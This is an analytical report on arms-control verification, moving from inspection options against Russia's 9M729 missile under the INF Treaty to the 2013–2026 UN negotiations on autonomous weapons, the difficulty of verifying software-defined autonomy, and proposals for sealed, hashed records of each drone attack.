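| Inspection right | What it might have revealed | How Russia could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits to declared bases, as before 2001 | A missile about half a metre longer than the legal 9M728 | Keep the missile at bases not on the list |
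| Permanent monitors at ballistic missile plants, as before 2001 | Nothing, because the 9M729 is a cruise missile | No need to |
| Permanent monitors at cruise missile plants | Shipments of a new missile, but not its range | Call it a naval missile, or assemble it elsewhere |
| Challenge inspections of suspected sites | The missile together with its mobile launcher | Delay the visit, move the equipment or refuse entry |
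| Examination of the fuel tank | The approximate range of the missile examined | Show a missile with a smaller tank |

Proving a violation would have taken several of these rights together. A visit to the right base could have shown that the 9M729 existed while Russia was still denying it, which would have saved years of argument, but it would not have shown how far the missile could fly. Meier notes that neither the INF Treaty nor any other arms-control treaty contains a procedure for determining a missile's range, because the negotiators expected each side to watch the other's tests. He also thought Washington might hesitate to inspect the missile if it feared finding no proof.

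Inspections might also have led Russia to pursue the missile differently rather than give it up. It could have developed the missile openly for ships, which was legal, and quietly designed a truck launcher to use later. That would still have been a gain, since a missile without tested launchers or trained crews is far less dangerous than a deployed one. Or Russia could have given notice and withdrawn from the treaty, as its officials had discussed before the first flight tests. The treaty would then have ended perhaps ten years earlier, but without a long dispute about who was lying.

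Stronger inspections would therefore most likely have exposed the violation earlier. They would have prevented it only if Russia wanted the treaty's limits on American missiles more than it wanted the 9M729.

### What the Russian records would show

Nobody outside the Russian government knows how it made that choice, because it has published no records of the decision and still denies the violation. Four facts would help most to show which explanation is right. The first is when its leaders approved the missile for use on land. If they did so before October 2007, the proposal for a worldwide ban was not a last attempt to avoid cheating. The others are whether its lawyers considered the tests legal, how likely its officials thought they were to be caught, and whether anyone proposed stopping after May 2013 and, if so, what they wanted in return.

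Russia's reasons for developing the 9M729 are hard to guess with confidence. The Soviet Union chose the illegal site of its Krasnoyarsk radar largely to save money, and the 9M729 may have had a similarly ordinary origin, such as a design bureau's wish to sell the army a version of a missile it was already building for the navy.

The American record is also incomplete, because Washington has not released records of the discussions in which officials decided to wait from 2011 until 2013 before confronting Russia. Those papers could show whether the delay came from doubt about the evidence or from reluctance to act on it. Better monitoring might have shortened a delay caused by doubt, but it would not have shortened one caused by reluctance.

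## Negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The INF Treaty defined the missiles it banned by their range, a physical property, and the United States and Russia still could not agree on the range of the 9M729. Rules for autonomous weapons would depend on whether a person or a machine chose the target, which is harder to observe. Governments have been discussing such rules since 2013. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a working definition and a set of elements for a possible instrument, and in November they gave themselves two more years to develop it.

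### Which weapons the talks cover

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets by comparing what its sensors detect with a description people have stored in it, such as the shape of a tank. As the Turkish news outlet Anews points out, the person using it may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where.

The operator of a remotely piloted drone picks the target and decides whether to fire. Many other weapons, including the 9M729 and the Tomahawk, steer themselves to a target that somebody chose before launch, so only their navigation is automatic.

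| Weapon | What steers it | Who or what chooses the target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | An operator | The operator | No |
| Cruise missile flying to set coordinates | The missile | Officers, before launch | No |
| Munition that searches an area for tanks and attacks those it finds | The munition | The munition | Yes |

The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a weapon with simple sensors can be autonomous. AI may, however, make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

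An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has spent years on the exact wording of the definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the group's draft in September 2025 covered weapons that could "select and engage" a target without human intervention, and delegates argued over the term "identify". By December, the group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) listed identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A weapon must perform every listed function to meet the definition, so adding a function narrows it.

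Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said for the record on 4 September 2026 that the group understood the final wording to define the weapons by what they are capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group did not adopt some states' proposals to define them by the purpose of their design or by their main function. A weapon that can find and attack targets by itself should therefore count even if its crew usually approve each shot. The INF Treaty's range rule for cruise missiles also depended on capability.

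The definition excludes weapons aimed at a specific target or group of targets that military personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which ones to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. During the drafting, one delegate objected to a version that also took account of the moment of attack, arguing in another United Nations transcript that people have already made the critical judgement once they have chosen the target.

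### From UN warnings to a draft text

Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace the first warnings to 2010, when Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, reported to the General Assembly on lethal robots. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The following year Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, urged governments to declare national moratoriums and asked for an expert panel to propose a framework within a year. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that governments responded slowly because the systems then in use had caused little public alarm, so the problem seemed to be one for the future.

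In 2013 Brazil and France suggested taking the subject to the CCW, and its parties agreed. The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners for a treaty often cite the laser protocol because it banned a weapon before armies used it widely. A serious drawback for them is that the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

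Experts met each year from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up the current group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people stay responsible for these weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The group could not agree whether new rules were needed.

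The consensus rule decided the outcome of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them. An American proposal to spend two years on a code of conduct won little support. The conference agreed to ten more days of talks in 2022, if funding allowed.

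Supporters of a treaty then also turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and in 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Such votes show how isolated the opponents are, but they are not binding and cannot override the CCW's consensus rule.

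Meanwhile, in 2023, the CCW parties gave the expert group a more concrete task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 and worked from a single draft, which in den Bosch revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. A year later 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

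### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though only because in den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock. The session actually ended in the early hours of the next day. Four days later he summarised the contents for diplomats preparing the Review Conference, and United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of their meeting, includes his summary. The agreed elements consist of:

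- the working definition;
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures to put it into practice;
- measures to reduce risks at different stages of a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and expected effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

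The elements take what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some uses outright and setting conditions on others. Delegates disagreed about how much of this approach remained after the final week of talks. France and Spain said that the report kept both tiers, Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect them, and Brazil complained that the group had weakened the prohibitions.

The earlier drafts help explain their disagreement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describe the text before the final cuts, and the statements of 8 September identify what was removed.

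| Subject | Drafts of summer 2026 | Adopted elements |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required | Absent |
| Control and human judgement | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with fewer measures |
| Legal review after a weapon has changed | Included | Absent |
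| Ethical considerations | Included | Absent |
| Weapons that target people | No specific prohibition | No specific prohibition |

The draft's detailed measures would have placed each weapon under a responsible chain of command and limited its targets, area and time of operation, and number of attacks. People would have been able to switch it off, and only a person could have changed its targets or mission. France and Norway both listed the limit on changing a mission among the omissions.

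Some of the cuts came from a dispute over "shall" and "should". On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, dropped a whole paragraph, according to the transcript of that day's session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, and the final version also lost its references to design and development, the stages at which a state decides whether a weapon will be able to choose its own targets.

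The report adds little to existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, takes part in the talks as an observer. It told the September meeting that the report mostly restates general principles, while developers and soldiers need specific guidance. It still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Positions on a binding treaty

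The ICRC wants a new protocol to the CCW. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use.

The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people because soldiers who are wounded or surrender may no longer be attacked, and it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a serious risk of attacking them. It makes a similar argument about objects. A civilian bus is a military target only while it carries troops, so a weapon that attacks buses may strike one that has gone back to carrying civilians. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which are always military targets.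 Earlier drafts included this restriction.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among the states that asked in September for a mandate to negotiate. Austria's delegate argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument.

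Russia's delegate said that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Russia also sees military and humanitarian advantages in them. It accepts that people must keep control over them but thinks each state should decide how.

The United States was less categorical. Its delegate praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for a mandate of several years to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies. Washington opposes binding rules, so it wants this clarification to create no new obligations. By asking for clarification, it partly concedes the other side's point, because there would be little to clarify if everyone already understood what the law required of these weapons. But clear guidance can be useful without being binding, and the United States may expect to agree to more detail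 if the text does not bind it.

In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the countries calling for new international law on autonomous weapons, but only for a ban on their use, which would still allow China to develop and stockpile them. In September 2026 China's delegate supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW and said that consensus-based negotiations should produce a mandate acceptable to all. The statement did not commit China to a binding treaty or rule one out.

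Several other governments with advanced armed forces also wanted to keep the discussions within the CCW. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology, and Türkiye said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Singapore's delegate sympathised with the goal of the treaty's supporters but said that a treaty would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities stayed out of it. Supporters can reply that a treaty can still set a standard that outsiders find hard to ignore, but that would not give Austria or Brazil any control over Russian or American weapons.

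### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press.

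The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. It gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on applying and implementing humanitarian law in relation to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. In 2028 the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The mandate's focus on applying existing law suits the United States and Russia, while the open question of legal form suits states that want a binding treaty.

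The main dispute was over the word "negotiate". Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that some delegations objected to it, so the conference agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate" when she described the mandate.

The change made less legal difference than the argument over it suggests. A mandate to negotiate would not have obliged anyone to accept a treaty, and Norway had proposed one that left the nature of the instrument open. Either way, every party can still block the final text. But "negotiate" would have made it harder for a government to treat the next two years as the further round of discussion that Russia had asked for in September. The new mandate still goes beyond the previous one, which was limited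 to elements of an instrument.

Anews reported that Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was still open, although Guterres had hoped states would conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, which counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, called the mandate watered down and complained that organisers had kept observers out of many of the discussions. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from carrying out its usual review of how well states were complying with the CCW.

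The majority could also have used Article 8 of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that under this article, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must call a negotiating conference if at least 65 parties agree. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would have been enough. But a majority can only start talks this way and cannot make the major military powers join the resulting protocol. An agreement reached outside the CCW would have the same problem.

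### What the elements provide for checking compliance

The group's report deals mainly with how each state should behave, and hardly at all with how other states could tell whether it does.

| Function | INF Treaty | Elements of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National legal review | None | Each state reviews weapons according to its own legal obligations |
| Reporting | Lists of missiles and sites, updated every six months | No required reports |
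| Consultation | Special Verification Commission | No dedicated body |
| Verification | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | None |
| Enforcement | Withdrawal, or suspension under general treaty law | No procedure between states |

The entries for the elements are based on in den Bosch's summary and on delegations' comments about the text, in which no inspectorate, reporting duty or procedure for violations appears. In a legal review, a government assesses for itself whether a weapon would be lawful. Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraph on reviews applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, and that it had not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty from which many states take their duty to review weapons. The group could not agree on when a state must review a weapon again after changing it. This matters for weapons that run on software, because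 an update could change how they choose targets.

The accountability measures concern people's responsibility for what a weapon does and do not give one state a way to hold another accountable. On reporting, the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law, and India proposed that they discuss national practice and share what works. Both ideas were for the group's future work.

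One statement seems to contradict the table. In the English transcript of 8 September, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the report's contents. This is probably a mistranslation. The French word *contrôle* can mean either control or checking, and the phrase appears in the list where other delegates put human control. No other delegation mentioned verification measures.

Governments also did not cite verification as a reason for opposing a treaty. At that meeting neither Russia nor the United States raised it as an objection, and China did not mention it. Supporters did not raise it either. The ICRC's August paper listed the provisions it thought a treaty would need beyond those in the draft, and none concerned verification.

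This silence does not mean that governments think a treaty would be easy to verify. States that reject binding rules have no need to argue about how to check them, and supporters have little reason to raise a difficulty that opponents have not. Opponents could still object to verification later, as opponents of a complete nuclear test ban did when they raised doubts about seismic monitoring.

Türkiye came close to raising this issue on 4 September, when it insisted in a statement for the record that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Inspectors trying to establish whether a weapon can choose its own targets would probably ask for some of these.

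## Why limits on autonomy are hard to check

Whether a weapon chooses its own targets depends mostly on its software. An inspector could spend a day examining a drone and still not know whether it needs a person to pick its targets.

### What an inspector would have to show

The CCW expert group's working definition is based on what a weapon can do, so an inspector could clear a weapon only by showing that it cannot identify, select and attack a target by itself. Watching an operator approve each shot would not be enough, because the crew might have switched off a mode that fires without approval. Similarly, a short demonstration flight of Russia's 9M729 would not have shown that the missile could not fly farther.

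The German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who has studied the verification of disarmament since 1985, explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the same armed drone can attack under remote control or on its own, depending only on its control software. Inspectors could in principle read the software, but armed forces would find that far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the software passed, the owner could soon upload a version that attacks autonomously. Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously.

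Reading the code might not show whether a weapon is covered either, because the definition leaves out weapons aimed at a target people have chosen. A drone that follows a tank its operator has marked needs software that recognises tanks, and so does a drone that searches for tanks by itself. Inspectors would have to work out what starts an attack as well as what the software can recognise. Altmann would also exempt automatic defences such as the American Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles at close range, so armed forces could lawfully keep some software that selects and attacks targets.

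A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays, machine guns and weapon mounts under the wings. Altmann thinks such a ban would be best for verification but is no longer realistic, because about 40 countries have armed drones and he does not expect them to give the drones up soon.

### Missiles and software compared

The INF Treaty shows how much easier verification is when the banned object is large and slow to build.

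| | INF missiles | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Banned feature | A range of 500 to 5,500 km from a ground launcher | Under a ban, the ability to choose and attack targets without a person |
| Counting | Each side listed its missiles, and inspectors checked the lists | Others may be able to count large drones or vessels, but not copies of software |
| Production | A few known plants | Many sites, often using commercial parts |
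| Launchers | Large vehicles of known types | Often the same as for remotely controlled weapons |
| Tests | Other states could track flights, which partly revealed range | Other states could track flights, but not see who chose the target |
| Change after an inspection | The owner had to build a missile or bring back a hidden one | The owner could upload new software |

The speed with which software can be changed would undermine short-notice inspections. Under the INF Treaty, host countries knew an inspection team was coming at least 20 hours before they learned which site it would visit, but that was too little time to turn an SS-20 into a legal missile. A drone unit could probably replace its software in that time and restore the old version after the inspectors left.

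Software is also easier to keep in reserve than missiles. Paul Nitze argued in 1988 that a hidden missile force would become unreliable without flight tests. Targeting software needs tests too, but a state could run them on legal drones. While an operator chose the real targets, the software could record which ones it would have attacked, and engineers could compare the two lists. The state could then load the software onto thousands of drones at the start of a war.

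American inspectors at the Votkinsk plant could tell banned missiles from legal ones by measuring and X-raying shipments. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may have the same size, weight and parts, in which case inspectors could not tell them apart by scanning them at the factory gate.

A few compliance questions under the INF Treaty were hard to check, such as the 9M729's fuel load and the software of the American launchers in Romania. Nearly every compliance question under a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to check in the same way.

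### When inspections endanger the inspected state

Governments rarely agree to limit arms, even though an agreement could save both sides the money they spend on an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the obstacle is inspection, because inspectors also learn things unrelated to the treaty that could help the inspectors' government in a war. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect everything.

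They work this out in a mathematical model with two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. In each period the state that might arm decides whether to try, and the attempt may fail. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer up to the whole of that saving as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the other state will comply if

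(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, *d* is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt, *S* is the saving, *G* is the gain from having the new weapon instead of a collapsed deal, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

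Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, a detection rate of about 22% is enough to deter cheating. If the chance is 20%, the required rate rises to about 63%. A state that already has good targeting software can arm very quickly by loading it, so other states would need a high chance of detecting the cheating to deter it.

The model also assumes that a successful attempt becomes known at once, because the cheater would want to use its new weapon in bargaining. This fits autonomous weapons poorly. Russia hid the 9M729 for years, and software is easier to hide than a missile. A state that can choose whether to reveal its new weapon has at least as much reason to cheat as one whose weapon becomes known at once.

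The model sets a maximum amount of monitoring as well as a minimum. The more inspectors learn about a state's forces, the better the monitoring side would do in a conflict with it, until that side would rather use its advantage than keep the deal. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance of detection, but deterring cheating requires 63%, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, some agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

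Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War illustrates the problem. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refused to open its drone software could likewise be hiding a violation or merely protecting the software.

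Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and could be counted by spies, but not aircraft or land forces. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" to check the number of ships or the size of their guns. Britain opposed inspections of other forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

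The INF Treaty is their example of a successful compromise. Washington gave up its demand for unlimited inspections, and a scanner at the factory gate could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a legal one. Soviet political leaders decided that their military was resisting inspections more to hide its incompetence than to protect real secrets.

These cases show that governments' worry about exposing secrets affected what they would accept, but not how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

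### When military and civilian technology look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of 24 military technologies, Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to control. One is distinguishability, or how easily others can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two uses share development and production methods, how owners deploy the technology, and how quickly a civilian item can become a military one. When distinguishability is low, other states need more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating.

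They call the other property integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can expose many other weapons and products. Inspecting a nuclear power plant, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why states have accepted nuclear inspections.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used widely |
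|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, such as long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits possible with satellites or restricted inspections, such as warships and cruise missiles |
| Hard to tell apart | Limits possible with intrusive inspections, such as nuclear material | "Dead zone", such as cyber weapons and drones since 2006 |

In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe place five cases there, and only one, biological weapons, led to an agreement. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspections.

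Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can move into this group. In the late 1950s and 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while American officials worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections risked revealing too much about American space systems.

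Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easy to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Later it put its missiles in underground silos and built larger rockets for space. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change for the success of the later talks, whereas in an earlier paper, Vaynman and Coe credited better satellites. Both probably helped, and Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites improved monitoring.

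Five cases are not many, and governments may have avoided limits on drones simply because they wanted drones. The theory also fits autonomous weapons imperfectly, because a treaty would have to separate military weapons that wait for a person's decision from military weapons that do not. A drone carrying a bomb is plainly military, but an inspector cannot tell from the bomb who chooses the drone's targets. Applying the theory to autonomy therefore means asking how easily others can tell permitted weapons from prohibited ones, which is a wider test than the original.

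### An armed drone and a large vessel

Limits on autonomy are especially hard to check for small armed drones. Factories can make them in large numbers from commercial parts, owners can store them almost anywhere, and a software change could make them autonomous. Inspecting the factories could also expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a visit to a civilian drone plant could help an enemy find targets for wartime attacks on a country's drone production, or help a commercial rival copy the plant's designs.

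Limits on large uncrewed warships look easier to check at first. These ships take a long time to build, need a shipyard and are visible to satellites at sea. Both theories suggest that other states could check a limit on their number or size with little or no inspection, as states did with battleships in the 1920s. An inspector could also count their missile tubes fairly easily.

A vessel might steer itself across an ocean and still need an officer on shore to approve each missile launch. To check that it needs this approval, inspectors would need access to its combat software, which a navy might also use on its crewed ships. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the vessel's size would make it easier to find but would not make inspecting its software safer for its owner.

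Governments could limit large armed uncrewed vessels as a class, but the limit would also cover vessels under full remote control, which many states would want to keep. A similar limit on small drones would be much harder to enforce because so many sites could make them.

### The judgement that verification was impossible

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, wrote that arms control of weapons using AI was "currently technically unverifiable" (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report). It reasoned that states had no feasible way to show one another whether a weapon was autonomous. They would have to give foreign inspectors short-notice access to the weapon's code, and would refuse because this would endanger the security of their systems.

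Verification was only one of the commission's reasons for opposing a global ban. It also thought that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, that a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey the law, and that states had not agreed on a definition. The expert group's working definition partly addresses the last objection, but inspectors would still have to verify compliance, which the commission thought impossible.

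The commission opposed a ban for several reasons, so it had an interest in finding one unverifiable. Altmann supports a ban but reaches almost the same conclusion about inspecting weapons in advance, which makes the technical judgement more convincing. Unlike the commission, he thinks outsiders could use protected records to check after an attack whether people had controlled it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) left open the possibility of limits on specific technologies if states could verify compliance. It urged the US defence and energy departments to develop ways of showing that a weapon worked as intended without revealing sensitive details.

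Researchers still doubt that the technology itself can be controlled. In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe expected efforts to restrict military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because any sign of the AI's purpose would be in opaque code that states would not want to share. Altmann noted in 2024 that verification still played little part in the debate on a ban, and it also played little part in the official statements of September 2026.

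### Signs that others can see

An opponent or observer could sometimes notice signs of an autonomous attack without seeing the weapon's code, but most of these signs have other possible explanations.

| Sign | Why it suggests autonomy | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No data link on the weapon | Nobody can direct it after launch | It is flying to a target that people chose beforehand |
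| Attacks continue under radio jamming | The weapon does not need an operator's signal | An operator is using a cable, or had already assigned the target |
| Reactions within a fraction of a second | No person had time to decide | It is a permitted automatic defence |
| Too many separate groups of drones for the operators available | Software is directing some of them | The drones are following planned routes, or there are more operators than observers think |
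| A manufacturer advertises autonomous strikes | The maker has a reason to know | The advertisement exaggerates |

Altmann suggests speed and the number of groups as signs that an attack was autonomous. If 200 drones split into 50 groups to attack different moving targets at the same time, and one operator can direct two groups, the attack needs 25 operators. If there were good evidence that the unit had only five operators, human control of the whole attack would be implausible, unless people had assigned the targets earlier.

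NSCAI cited the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan, which advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The advertisement is a reason to investigate the drone, but it is not evidence of how any army has used it.

A strong combination of these signs could show that a weapon had attacked without human control, but their absence would not prove that a human was in control, since a drone with a working data link may also be able to attack without one. In wartime, the enemy would usually be best placed to see the signs, and other governments would have reason to doubt its account, much as some of Washington's allies doubted the American case against the 9M729.

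### How autonomous weapons in Ukraine are

Accounts differ even on the war in Ukraine, which ought to be the best place to look for such signs. Altmann wrote in April 2024 that weapons able to search an area and attack what they found did not yet exist, although early models might have been used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard wrote early in 2026 that autonomous weapons were causing casualties daily in the war and called them a "battlefield reality".

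Weapons may well have changed that much in two years, but Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, made the remark in an opinion article. It gives no figures and does not name the weapons or describe how they chose targets. The article supports the view that autonomous weapons are in use, but does not show how common they are or how much they decide on their own.

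Any count of autonomous attacks depends heavily on the definition. A drone might lose its signal after its operator marks a vehicle, then steer itself into that vehicle. Some people would call that an autonomous attack, but under the expert group's definition the operator chose the target. If the drone instead picks a different vehicle after losing its signal, it has selected the target itself. Video of the explosion might look the same in both cases.

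Wreckage could help in some cases, as it did with the 9M729. A drone's remains might include a camera and a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but these parts would not show which program was running. An investigator would need a readable memory chip or the operator's records.

### Rules on use

A rule about how states use weapons would avoid some of these difficulties. Altmann proposes requiring an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. Investigators would then need to establish what happened in particular attacks, rather than prove that thousands of stored drones lacked a capability. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend limiting behaviour when a technology falls in the dead zone. They cite the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an earlier narrow rule. It restricted the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons, which others could observe more easily than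 production.

The elements agreed in September 2026 are closer to this approach than the earlier drafts were, because they omit the references to design and development and so drop some of the obligations that would have been hardest to verify.

A serious weakness of a rule on use, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. In peacetime there would be few attacks to investigate, and a state could lawfully build a large autonomous force. If it then broke the rule at the start of a war, the other parties would learn of the violation only once the weapons were in action.

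States sometimes accept commitments that nobody can verify. NSCAI recommended that the United States, Russia and China promise that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, although it said they could not verify this. It thought the promise could still reduce danger, because a state that believed its rivals were not automating nuclear launches would have less reason to automate its own. The case for unverified promises is weaker for drones. Blanchard notes that autonomous weapons can keep operating after losing their signal, help armies that are short of soldiers, and be cheap enough to lose. An army that gave up those advantages would want more than a promise that its enemy had done the same.

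## Methods proposed for verifying limits on autonomous weapons

The most developed proposal for verifying limits on autonomous weapons is to check attacks instead of stored weapons. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann first set it out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They suggested that armed forces keep evidence of every order to attack in a form they could not alter undetected, so that an international body could examine it later. Altmann made the case for the proposal again in 2024.

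### Sealed records of each attack

For a strike by a remotely controlled drone, the scheme has six steps:

1. The operator's console saves the video and data it displayed, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands given. The record also identifies the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key without which the weapon will not work.
2. The console condenses the record into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a digital fingerprint.
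3. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash with the time of the order. Its hardware and software are open to examination, unlike those of a sealed black box.
4. The console sends the hash and the time over its data link to a second glass box on the drone. That box also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
5. The treaty body collects the hashes and times at regular inspections or over a secure channel. The state keeps the full records.
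6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the body can ask for a record, compute its hash again and compare the two.

A hash works as a fingerprint because the same input always gives the same string, while even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Nobody can work back from those characters to the text, so a state can hand over the hash of a strike record without revealing its contents.

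### What a matching fingerprint proves

Suppose an operator orders an attack on a truck at 10:42:07 on 14 March, and one second later the console deposits a hash of the file recording the order with the treaty body. The drone's glass box records the launch at 10:42:09. In September the other side alleges that the drone chose the truck itself. The treaty body requests the file, applies the same hash function and gets the same 64 characters, which shows that the file existed before the launch and has not been altered since.

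The match proves that the file has not changed since 10:42:08 on 14 March. A state could try to cheat by preparing two files with the same hash, one true and one false, and choosing between them later. With SHA-256, finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years for a computer making a billion billion attempts a second. The times and the copy of the hash on the drone also show that the order came before the launch and that the drone was in contact with that console.

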